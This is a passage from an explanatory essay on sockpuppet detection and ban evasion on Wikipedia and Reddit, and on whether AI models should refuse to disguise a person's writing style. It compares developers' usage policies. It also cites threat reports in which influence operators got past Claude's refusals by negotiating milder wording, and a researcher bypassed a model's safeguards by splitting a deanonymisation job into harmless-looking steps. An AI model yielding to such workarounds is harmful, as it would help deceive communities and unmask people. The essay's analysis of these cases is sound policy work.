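The first and third columns use the same facts but different comparison groups. The first uses newcomers in general, and the third uses other people who care about the reservoir. A clerk can make the same correction without software by asking, for each clue, how many innocent editors of that article would show it too.

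The starting odds may also be too generous. If the site has banned 50 people who are equally likely to return, the odds that a newcomer is Harrow Lane's owner are about 1 to 50,000, and even the uncorrected product of 28,000 gives a probability of only 36%. This problem matters most when software searches a long list of banned accounts for a match, and least when a report names one account for a specific reason, such as the newcomer defending a paragraph that only that account had defended.

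### When the style does not match

Clerks also use style to rule people out. The detector in the example fails to flag 30% of evaders and 95% of other people, so "no match" has a ratio of 30 / 95, or about 0.32. If the other clues had brought the odds to 2 to 1, this result would lower them to about 0.6 to 1, and the clerk would probably not pursue the case.

Once every evader uses a model, the detector finds a mismatch for 95% of evaders, as it does for innocent users. A mismatch then has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds at 2 to 1, so it is no longer evidence of innocence. If only half of evaders use a model, the detector catches 37.5% of them. A mismatch then has a ratio of about 0.66 and lowers the odds to 1.3 to 1, while a match still has a ratio of 7.5. A match therefore keeps more of its value as evidence against careless evaders than a mismatch does as evidence for innocent users.

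Innocent people have few other ways to clear themselves. They can't ask for a CheckUser, and according to Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy, the tool can't confirm with certainty that two accounts are unconnected. Someone wrongly suspected may not learn of the report until they are blocked.

### Who gets accused by mistake

Wikipedia has no count of wrongful accusations. Raszewski and De Kock found that it doesn't archive investigations of falsely accused accounts together, which made it impractical to work out even the proportion of accusations that volunteers confirm. Most of what is known comes from cases that became scandals.

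In November 2007 the Wikipedia administrator Durova blocked an account named "!!" as a sockpuppet. She refused to publish her evidence, saying it would teach sockpuppet owners how she worked. She had shown it to some other administrators, somebody leaked it, and Wikipedia's arbitrators were among those who found it insufficient. She apologised and resigned as an administrator. Reagle, in *Durova*, accepts that investigators will talk in private, but argues that they must publish their evidence before the community can rely on it. Published methods do help evaders, but secrecy had also kept the mistake from people who could have caught it. The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2007) describes another case from the same weeks, in which an arbitrator proposed annotating the log of an editor named MatthewHoffman to show that his blocks as a sockpuppet had been unjustified.

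In the 2015 case of Grant Shapps, the Conservative Party chairman, the CheckUser linked an account called Contribsx to two older accounts, and then linked Contribsx to Shapps or somebody close to him. The Conversation's *Wikipedia sockpuppetry* (2015), by a former CheckUser, gives reasons to doubt both inferences. The older accounts had been idle for about five years, while technical records usually went back only a couple of months. Technical evidence also cannot conclusively connect an account to a real person.

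The accusation became public during a general election campaign. According to Channel 4's *Grant Shapps*, Wikipedia's audit subcommittee later found no evidence that definitively connected Contribsx with any individual, and criticised the CheckUser for keeping inadequate records. Nobody has found out who Contribsx was. Shapps lost his place in the cabinet after the election, though Channel 4 says earlier controversies had already made it harder for him to rebut the story.

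Less prominent people are at risk for more ordinary reasons. Newcomers who care about a disputed subject resemble whoever was banned over it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD, 2024) tested this kind of resemblance in *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* by grouping edits according to their meaning. Some groups contained one person's sockpuppets, typically where the person kept making the same change. Most groups, however, probably reflected a shared topic, and they did not separate legitimate editors from the rest. Wikipedia's policy adds to the risk by letting administrators apply a banned user's sanctions to a new user who behaves the same way in the same context and seems to be there only for that purpose.

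People on a shared network face a similar problem. Wikipedia advises people who share a computer or a connection to declare it on their user pages, which reveals that they live or work together. It advises closely connected editors who don't want to do that to avoid each other's subjects. Unregistered editors have temporary accounts that expire after 90 days, and Wikipedia's page on these accounts warns that someone whose account expires in the middle of a discussion may appear to be using two accounts.

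Location can count against people too. In April 2018 Reddit published a list of 944 accounts it suspected of Russian manipulation. Global Voices' *In the fight against pro-Kremlin bots, tech companies are suspending regular users* (2018) quotes a user who had three accounts on the list and said they just happened to be from Russia. Outsiders could not check Reddit's reasons, so we have only the user's word for this, but a rule that treated a Russian connection as suspicious would produce this kind of mistake.

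People writing in a second language can come under suspicion whether or not they use a language model. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors of machine-written text on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American schoolchildren. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays but very few of the American ones. The likely reason is that many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of a machine, and people with smaller vocabularies write more predictably. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. Newer detectors may be fairer, but a moderator who treats a flag as a sign of evasion would pass on any such bias to innocent people who write imperfect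 English. People who do use a model to polish their English are likely to be flagged correctly, and their comments will also resemble other people's polished comments.

Some people keep a separate account for their own safety. Raszewski and De Kock point to Wikipedia's list of people imprisoned for editing it, and wrongly linking these editors' accounts can do them more harm than a block. Following the rules gives them limited protection. Wikipedia's policy advises editors to consider telling the arbitrators about a private account that is likely to attract scrutiny, but it warns that CheckUsers and arbitrators won't necessarily conceal the connection if somebody exposes it on the site. Even harmless copy-editing may look like sockpuppetry if the main account edits the same article.

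Strict rules on identity can also protect administrators from complaints. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) examined edits made through Tor, software that hides a person's network address. It describes someone who used Tor in 2007 to accuse two administrators of running accounts that deliberately argued the opposing side badly. The accusation may have been unfair, but people whom administrators can identify take a risk when they make such complaints. Wikipedia's policy generally bars them from using undisclosed second accounts in discussions about how the site is run.

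### Proving who it is or judging what they do

Moderators could avoid many of these mistakes with a conduct-based policy, which judges each account only by what it does, regardless of who owns it. Wikipedia's rules are identity-based, so a ban applies to a person, and any account belonging to that person must be blocked. The word "behaviour" can obscure this, because volunteers who block a sockpuppet "on behaviour" often mean that it behaves like a banned account, which is a conclusion about identity.

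Some harm exists only because one person is behind several accounts. Wikipedia's three-revert rule allows each person at most three reversals of other people's edits on a page within 24 hours. If two accounts each make two reversals, both look harmless until somebody shows that they have the same owner and that the owner has therefore broken the rule. Similarly, if someone uses one account for good work and another for vandalism, a moderator who looked at the accounts separately might reasonably leave the first one alone.

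Good conduct can also help a banned editor gain power. In 2021 one known as Icewhiz nearly became a Wikipedia administrator through a second account. Readers debated the case in The Signpost, and one thought it melodramatic to say that the editor's success would have meant the end of Wikipedia. But administrators can block other people and see temporary accounts' IP addresses, and candidates are asking to be trusted as people. Wikipedia therefore expects them to disclose their past accounts, privately if necessary.

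Victims of harassment also have reason to care who is behind an account. The Reddit user described earlier, who spent six hours urging people to kill themselves, could do the same under each new name if moderators always waited for fresh misconduct. Someone who was stalked by a banned member might not want the stalker back, even if the new account were polite.

The case for judging conduct begins with the purpose of blocks, which, under Wikipedia's policy, is "to prevent damage or disruption to Wikipedia, not to punish users". If a banned person returns and edits well, there is little damage to prevent. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who now criticises it, describes a fairly decent contributor who wakes up to a permanent block, can continue only by opening a new account, and is blocked again when somebody notices. He concludes that indefinite blocks are not often deserved. A community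 that agreed could let people return after a fixed time, which would remove one reason to hide.

Conduct is also easier to prove. The evidence is a public edit or comment, so the accused can answer it and anyone can review the decision. Rewriting tools don't weaken this evidence, because an insulting comment must still contain the insult. In the Contribsx case, a moderator judging conduct would have had to show what was wrong with the account's edits, and could have done so without mentioning Shapps. The former CheckUser writes that self-promotion on Wikipedia is frowned upon but not enough for a ban.

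Votes are less of an obstacle to a conduct-based policy than they seem. Under Wikipedia's policy, the arguments should decide a discussion, not the number of people who made them, and participants may give new accounts much less weight in a vote. Ten fake supporters then achieve little, even if nobody proves who runs them. This again disadvantages honest newcomers, whose votes also count for less.

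In practice, a moderator can act on conduct when an account is already doing harm, and consider who owns it only when the harm depends on accounts sharing an owner. In those cases, the moderator needs to decide how sure to be before acting. If a community considers blocking an innocent newcomer nine times as bad as missing an evader, it should block only when the odds that the account is an evader are better than 9 to 1. Of the four results in the table, only the first meets that threshold, and it rests on the mistaken assumption that the clues are independent. Watching an account harms its owner much less than blocking it, so the odds of 2 to 5 in the last column could justify watching. A CheckUser request falls between the two because it exposes private data even when the suspect is innocent.

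A wrong block also does more harm when its target can't easily get it reversed. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's systems delete Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal is often through more AI. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled for the first time on a permanently disabled account. It upheld the ban on the account, which had threatened a journalist with violence, but called for transparent rules and a fair appeals process after receiving more than 750 public comments (*Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*). Moderators need such rules and appeals even when they judge accounts by their conduct.

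Few organisations publish how often appeals succeed. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* gives figures for its AI services, which are not a community and where most bans are for misuse. Between January and June 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. Appeals amounted to only 3.5% of bans, so these figures can't show how many of the other bans were mistaken.

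Communities can also limit how style evidence is used. Ladsgroup, who built the comparison tool for CheckUsers, points out that a Wikipedia edition could forbid blocks based on such tools, or forbid volunteers from considering their results when deciding whether to run a check. Outsiders could still run the same comparison under Wikipedia's licence and privacy policy.

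## Should a language model refuse to disguise someone's writing style?

Moderators can only judge what reaches their site, but the companies that run language models could act earlier by training their models to refuse to help people hide how they write. Whether that would do more good than harm depends on what the person asks for and how much a model can infer about the reason.

### Four requests

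Suppose that four people each paste a comment into an AI assistant:

- One asks for a clearer version.
- Another asks for a version that nobody could recognise as theirs, and gives no reason.
- A nurse asks for the same thing because she is about to report unsafe staffing at her hospital, and her managers have years of her emails. Someone whose stalker reads the same forums might ask for it too.
- The owner of Harrow Lane, the blocked account in the reservoir dispute, asks for the same thing and explains that Wikipedia has banned them and they want to come back unnoticed.

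These are the clarity, unexplained, protective and declared requests. The assistant sees only the comment and any explanation that comes with it. It has no list of people banned from Wikipedia, and it can't check that the nurse is a nurse. Harrow Lane's owner could send any of the four. The clarity request would disguise the owner's style fairly well, since Malik and Awan found that a rewrite for clarity and professionalism removed most of the style that LUAR detects. The requests differ much more in what the person tells the assistant than in the text it returns.

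### What the developers' rules cover

Developers publish two kinds of rules. A usage policy tells customers what they may do with a product, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. A model specification describes how the model itself should behave. A customer can break the usage policy even when the model follows its specification, for example by having the model tidy up a comment and then posting it from a sockpuppet.

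Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most explicit wording on fake accounts. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Anthropic prohibits fake personas and accounts that mislead people about who is behind them or how widely a view is held, and names sockpuppets as an example. It also prohibits customers from building tools to create sockpuppet accounts. A broader clause forbids circumventing "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Reddit and Wikipedia both prohibit ban evasion, so this clause covers the declared request.

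Anthropic also forbids using a different account to get around a ban, but that clause is in the part of its policy on abuse of its own services, so it applies to people Anthropic has banned. A separate rule for AI agents, which can register accounts by themselves, forbids creating or managing multiple accounts to evade detection or get around a platform's safeguards.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are less specific. They prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" but don't mention fake accounts or other sites' bans, and the clause on circumventing safeguards covers only OpenAI's own. OpenAI's help page about political campaigning goes further, prohibiting fake comments, fake testimonials and "other astroturfed activity" (faked grassroots support). That would cover ten invented residents writing to the council about the reservoir, but it is less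 clear that it covers one banned editor arguing about an article.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions", and impersonating a person in order to deceive. It also forbids content that helps people circumvent "abuse protections". The heading above that clause covers other companies' services as well as Google's, so the clause might apply to evading a forum's ban, but its only example is manipulating Google's model. Another clause forbids claiming, in order to deceive, that generated content was created solely by a human. An editor with no ban or sockpuppets could break this rule by having a model polish a talk-page comment and then telling a suspicious administrator that no model was involved.

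The table applies this wording to the four requests.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Allowed, but doubtful on a site that bans AI text | Allowed | Allowed, unless the person then denies using a model |
| Unexplained | No clause against it | No clause against it | No clause against it |
| Protective | No clause against hiding one's style, but an invented persona might break the rules | No clause against it | No clause against it, and Google may make exceptions for substantial public benefit |
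| Declared | Prohibited | Probably prohibited as deceit | Probably prohibited as a deceptive action |

The protective request is the hard case under Anthropic's wording. The nurse misleads nobody by withholding her name, but if she also posed as a patient's daughter, she would be using a fake persona to mislead readers about where the report came from. Anthropic's examples (astroturfing, fake reviews, bots that claim to be human) suggest that the company was thinking of manipulation, not frightened employees, but the clause has no exception for them.

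The same policies protect people who write under pseudonyms. Anthropic forbids customers to identify someone from anonymous or pseudonymous activity in order to harass, intimidate or surveil them. It allows content moderation that isn't done for these purposes, so a clerk could presumably use Anthropic's model to compare Harrow Lane with Pelham9.

#### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and an instruction is usually the clearest signal of what a person wants.

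Under these values, a model should help with the clarity request, and probably with the unexplained one, since the instruction is clear and no harm is visible. Care and human agency strengthen the case for helping the nurse. The instruction in the declared request is just as clear, but honesty and harm minimization count against helping, and the values alone don't determine how much harm a returning editor does. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), set the goal of preventing "serious harm to users or others". That might cover an editor who resumes a harassment campaign, but hardly one who rejoins a quarrel about a reservoir.

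In March 2026, OpenAI argued against training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would have OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model trained according to this argument should not refuse the unexplained request because it thinks anonymity is bad for communities, or help Harrow Lane's owner because the ban sounds unfair. It would need a rule to refuse the declared request, and the only relevant wording in OpenAI's usage policies is the general word "deceit".

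Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice, but mainly criticizes it because many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases. A request to disguise someone's writing style with no reason given is a difficult case because it lacks nearly all the information needed to decide it.

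### The case for refusing

One argument for refusing is that it makes evading a ban harder. Someone angry about losing an account may open another but lack the patience to look for a tool that will disguise their writing. If the assistant declines, they may give up, or come back in their own style and be easy to spot.

Refusal would work best on impulsive people, who are also the least likely to think of disguising their style. Someone who considers stylometry is probably more determined.

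Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two cases in which people kept going after the company's model, Claude, refused a request. In one, the operators were building a platform that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X (formerly Twitter) to influence Malaysian politics. When Claude refused parts of the work, they negotiated milder wording and continued. In the other, Claude would not name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

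These cases make refusal look more futile than it is. Anthropic reported on operations that were notable because they persisted, and people who gave up after one refusal would not appear in such a report. The operators were also professionals with clients or employers, unlike a hobbyist who wants a paragraph restored.

Another argument is that refusal at least blocks abuse when users reveal their purpose. This would matter little if nobody did, but people can be remarkably frank with an AI model. One of the operators in Anthropic's report, who produced invented news for rural Bangladesh, named the program "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Iranian operators hid behind foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their own institutions in conversation. Some banned users will surely be as open about evading a forum ban.

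Users who admit they want to deceive a site's moderators may stop admitting it if assistants start refusing them, and refusing would then do less good. But not wanting to knowingly help with the deception is still a reason to refuse, whatever the results. Similarly, a locksmith shouldn't open a door for a customer who says the house belongs to somebody else, even if the customer could go to another locksmith.

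A model that refuses also respects a community's right to exclude people. Volunteers who run a forum can reasonably decide that a person who harassed its members may not come back, and a company whose model helps that person return in disguise overrides their decision. Some bans are mistaken, but the model has only the banned person's account and no way to check it. It can help write an appeal, which is useful to someone wrongly banned and deceives no one.

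A community's right to exclude people does not include a right to know who every member is, and many communities allow private second accounts. So this argument supports refusing someone who says they want to evade a ban, but hardly supports refusing someone who asks for the same help without explaining why.

### The case against refusing

#### People who need to hide

Wang's doctoral thesis, *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models* (2025), opens with a lawsuit over an anonymous review on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers. The review, called "A Scandal!", criticised Machine Zone, a mobile game company, and questioned what its chief executive had told staff about funding. Machine Zone sued the unknown reviewer for breach of contract and demanded that Glassdoor identify them. A trial court sided with the company, but an appeal court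 reversed the decision and held that Glassdoor could assert its contributors' right to speak anonymously.

Wang points out that the reviewer was lucky, because the company never tried stylometry. It had a list of suspects and could have trained a program on their reports, memos and emails. The review even contained the kind of slip that clerks on Wikipedia look for, a missing "of" in "a total value 3 billion dollars".

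An employer is much better placed than a moderator to identify someone by their writing style. Wang cites research in which programs picked the right author from 50 candidates more than 90% of the time, given a few thousand words by each. A moderator may have only a handful of short edits. Stylometry is therefore a greater threat to the nurse than to Harrow Lane's owner, and a refusal would take more protection from her than it would give Wikipedia.

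An evader can tell the same story as the nurse, and a model has no way to check it. A developer could stop such lies from working only by making the model refuse the nurse too. But the lie gains the evader little, since an ordinary rewrite already removes much of the evidence.

#### Models that unmask people

Language models also make pseudonymous people easier to identify, so it would be odd for developers to sell that ability while refusing to help people disguise their writing style. Lermen and colleagues name doxxing (publishing a private person's identity) and stalking among the threats. In one experiment, they gave an AI agent transcripts of interviews with scientists about their research. Anthropic had released the transcripts after removing some details. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists they tried, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct.

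Rules against unmasking give only partial protection. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier attack on the same transcripts in which the researcher got past a model's safeguards by splitting the job into steps that each looked harmless.

This argument is weaker than it first appears, because these systems rely mainly on what people disclose. Rewriting the nurse's report would leave the ward, the dates and the staffing figures in place, and her managers may need nothing else to identify her. If an assistant changes her style without warning her about those details, she may feel safer than she is. The risk of identification is a good reason to help her, but changing her style alone doesn't remove that risk.

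#### What a model can't see

To stop ban evaders who don't say what they are doing, a developer has to guess which requests are theirs. In a hypothetical day of 10,000 rewriting requests, 100 come from people evading a ban.

| Request | Total | From evaders | From other people | Other people per evader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unexplained | 150 | 25 | 125 | 5 |
| Protective | 40 | 5 | 35 | 7 |
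| Clarity | 9,800 | 60 | 9,740 | 162 |

A model that refuses only the declared requests turns away 10 of the 100 evaders and nobody else. If it also refuses the unexplained requests, it turns away 35 evaders and 125 other people. Most evaders are in the last row, and a model can't refuse them without refusing almost everyone.

Even these figures overstate the benefit of refusal, because they assume that a refused evader gives up. If half of the evaders who made unexplained requests ask for a clearer version instead, the model stops 12 or 13 of them and still turns away 125 other people, or about ten for each evader it stops. Some honest people will rephrase too, but others will accept the refusal and post in their own style, which is riskiest for those with a stalker or a vindictive employer.

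It is unknown how many requests to disguise writing style come from ban evaders, though a developer could estimate this from its own logs far better than an outsider could. The argument for fulfilling unexplained requests would be weaker if most of them came from evaders. It seems unlikely that most do, given how many ordinary reasons people have to want privacy.

#### The same result from other tools

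If a language model refuses to disguise a user's writing style but agrees to rewrite the text for clarity, the user can still get much of the disguise, as Malik and Awan's results on ordinary rewriting show. Their small model also ran on a laptop. Wang found that freely downloadable models with eight to nine billion parameters hid authors better than the much larger commercial models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and no company monitors its use on someone's own computer.

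Refusals by the big companies may still help, because people often use whatever is convenient. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, so they had to use VPNs, which hide a person's location. They could instead have run a Chinese model on their own machines, where OpenAI couldn't have banned them. OpenAI had previously described this as the approach favoured in China's "cyber special operations".

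An organisation that disguises its writing every day may still prefer the best model on the market, but a person who wants a few comments reworded can use a much less capable one. Small models therefore probably make refusal less effective against individual evaders.

### How models respond, and whose accounts companies close

In several experiments described earlier, researchers asked commercial models to disguise or imitate an author's style, and Wang's thesis did so with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models evidently complied often enough for the researchers to score the results. But the researchers were studying how well the disguise worked, not how often a model declined, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models respond when a user gives no reason for the request. They provide no evidence of how models respond when the user states a purpose.

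A researcher could easily run a direct test by sending the same comments to several models with each of the four requests, counting the refusals, and measuring how much style survives in the rewrites. If a model refuses the declared request but removes just as much style when asked for clarity, its refusal keeps it from knowingly helping with a disguise but does not protect the forum.

Reports of closed accounts are easier to find. Anthropic's threat report covers nine influence operations, several of which ran large numbers of fake personas:

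- One customer account, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, supplied about 70 invented news sites, with a matching X account for each and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.
- A single user in Kenya produced political tweets in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments by ordinary people.
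- A group aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts to copy an activist's writing style, then used the imitation to talk to his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, they did not realise that an AI was involved.

OpenAI has closed accounts for similar reasons. The Chinese operators described in its June report posed as Americans, immigrants, students and mothers, and in one work report they discussed keeping backup accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community".

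All of these were organised campaigns. None of Anthropic's nine cases, or OpenAI's two in June, concerns a person who used a model to evade a forum ban. That doesn't show that such people are rare, because companies publish their most notable cases and one person rewriting a few comments would leave little for an investigator to notice. Anthropic's count of banned accounts, mentioned earlier, doesn't show how common ban evaders are either, because it covers violations of every kind.

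The reports show that AI companies also have a ban evasion problem. The user in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects that person to try again, so it has built detectors for the operation's behavior. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned a year after OpenAI first wrote about it, this time also using other companies' AI tools. In the Kenya case, Anthropic acted on a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform.

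### Comparing the options

#### Refuse only declared evasion

This option does very little harm to honest people. A novelist may have a character who evades a ban, and a moderator may want examples for testing a detector, but the rest of the conversation will usually make their purpose clear. Someone who was wrongly banned from a community would not get help with a disguise but could still get help with an appeal.

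Refusal also stops few evaders, and it can teach people to hide their reasons, which are often all a model has to distinguish a nurse from a harasser. Developers can limit this damage by keeping the refusal narrow, so that people with good reasons can state them without being refused. The model should also take into account what a user said earlier in the conversation. If Harrow Lane's owner states the aim, is refused and then asks for a "clearer" version of the same comment, the purpose has not changed.

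#### Offer light editing

Alternatively, a model could correct only spelling and grammar. Malik and Awan found that this removes far less of a person's style than a full rewrite. Ban evasion aside, it is a good default for people who only want their mistakes fixed, because they keep their own voice.

If language models refused to disguise anyone's writing style, people who write in a second language or have dyslexia would lose one of the most useful things these models do, because they often need whole sentences recast. The nurse would get almost no protection, and ban evaders would be somewhat inconvenienced until they found another tool.

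Malik and Awan suggest a more flexible approach, a "fingerprint budget" that lets users choose how much of their style an assistant keeps. They also suggest that developers could train assistants to preserve style. The budget is hard to reconcile with refusing to disguise someone's style, since a user could choose to keep none of it. But people now lose their style without noticing, and a budget would at least make that a choice.

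#### Watch for many personas in one customer account

An AI company can look at a customer's activity as a whole. One reworded comment is no sign of abuse, but fifty posts written as fifty different strangers, all making the same point, are hard to explain innocently. Anthropic argues that it can catch such operations while people are still building them, whereas a social media site usually sees them once the posts are circulating. The evidence is also much better than a style comparison. In the French case, the sites shared hosting, and on one day they published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another.

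Operators can respond by spreading the work across several accounts, as the Bangladeshi user did with 29, or across several AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an operation may use different models at different stages, so no single company sees all of it. Companies can exchange tips, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over Kenya. This option would also miss Harrow Lane's owner, because someone with one replacement account has only one persona.

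Counting personas could wrongly flag honest customers who write in many voices for a living, such as novelists, ghostwriters, and agencies that run social media accounts for dozens of shops. The Kenyan user produced posts for retail brands with the same template as the political ones, so the two kinds of work can look alike. A high count should therefore lead to human review rather than an automatic ban.

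Monitoring creates a less obvious risk for people like the nurse. If the AI company keeps her conversation, it has both her original draft, in her own style, and the disguised version. In the Machine Zone case, the employer went to Glassdoor for the reviewer's identity, but an employer today might go to the AI company instead. People who understand this risk will prefer to run a model on their own computer, where no safeguard operates, and so will the most determined evaders.

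Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes gentler enforcement, in which Google notifies people when it confirms a violation and imposes further consequences for repeated violations. A notice gives an honest customer a chance to explain before losing access, but it also warns a dishonest customer that Google has detected the violation.

#### Leave enforcement to the platforms

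Reddit knows which accounts it has banned, and Wikipedia's CheckUsers can compare network data. An AI company has neither. It also can't apply every community's rules, since one forum may allow a second account while another may ban people for it. There is a strong case for letting each community enforce its own decisions and letting the assistant edit text without policing its use, as a word processor does.

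Leaving everything to the platforms would harm people who may never use a language model. Volunteer moderators would get no help with a problem that AI companies made worse, and they would probably respond with stricter rules for everybody, such as longer waiting periods, higher karma thresholds or proof of personhood. Newcomers and people who need a private second account would suffer most. A model would also knowingly help someone who says they intend to go back and harass people, which is hard to defend.

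Platforms and AI companies could in theory share data so that an assistant would know that its user had lost an account on Wikipedia. But somebody would have to link people's AI accounts to their pseudonymous accounts on every participating site. That would expose far more honest people than refusing every unexplained request would, and it would create the record that the nurse is trying to avoid.
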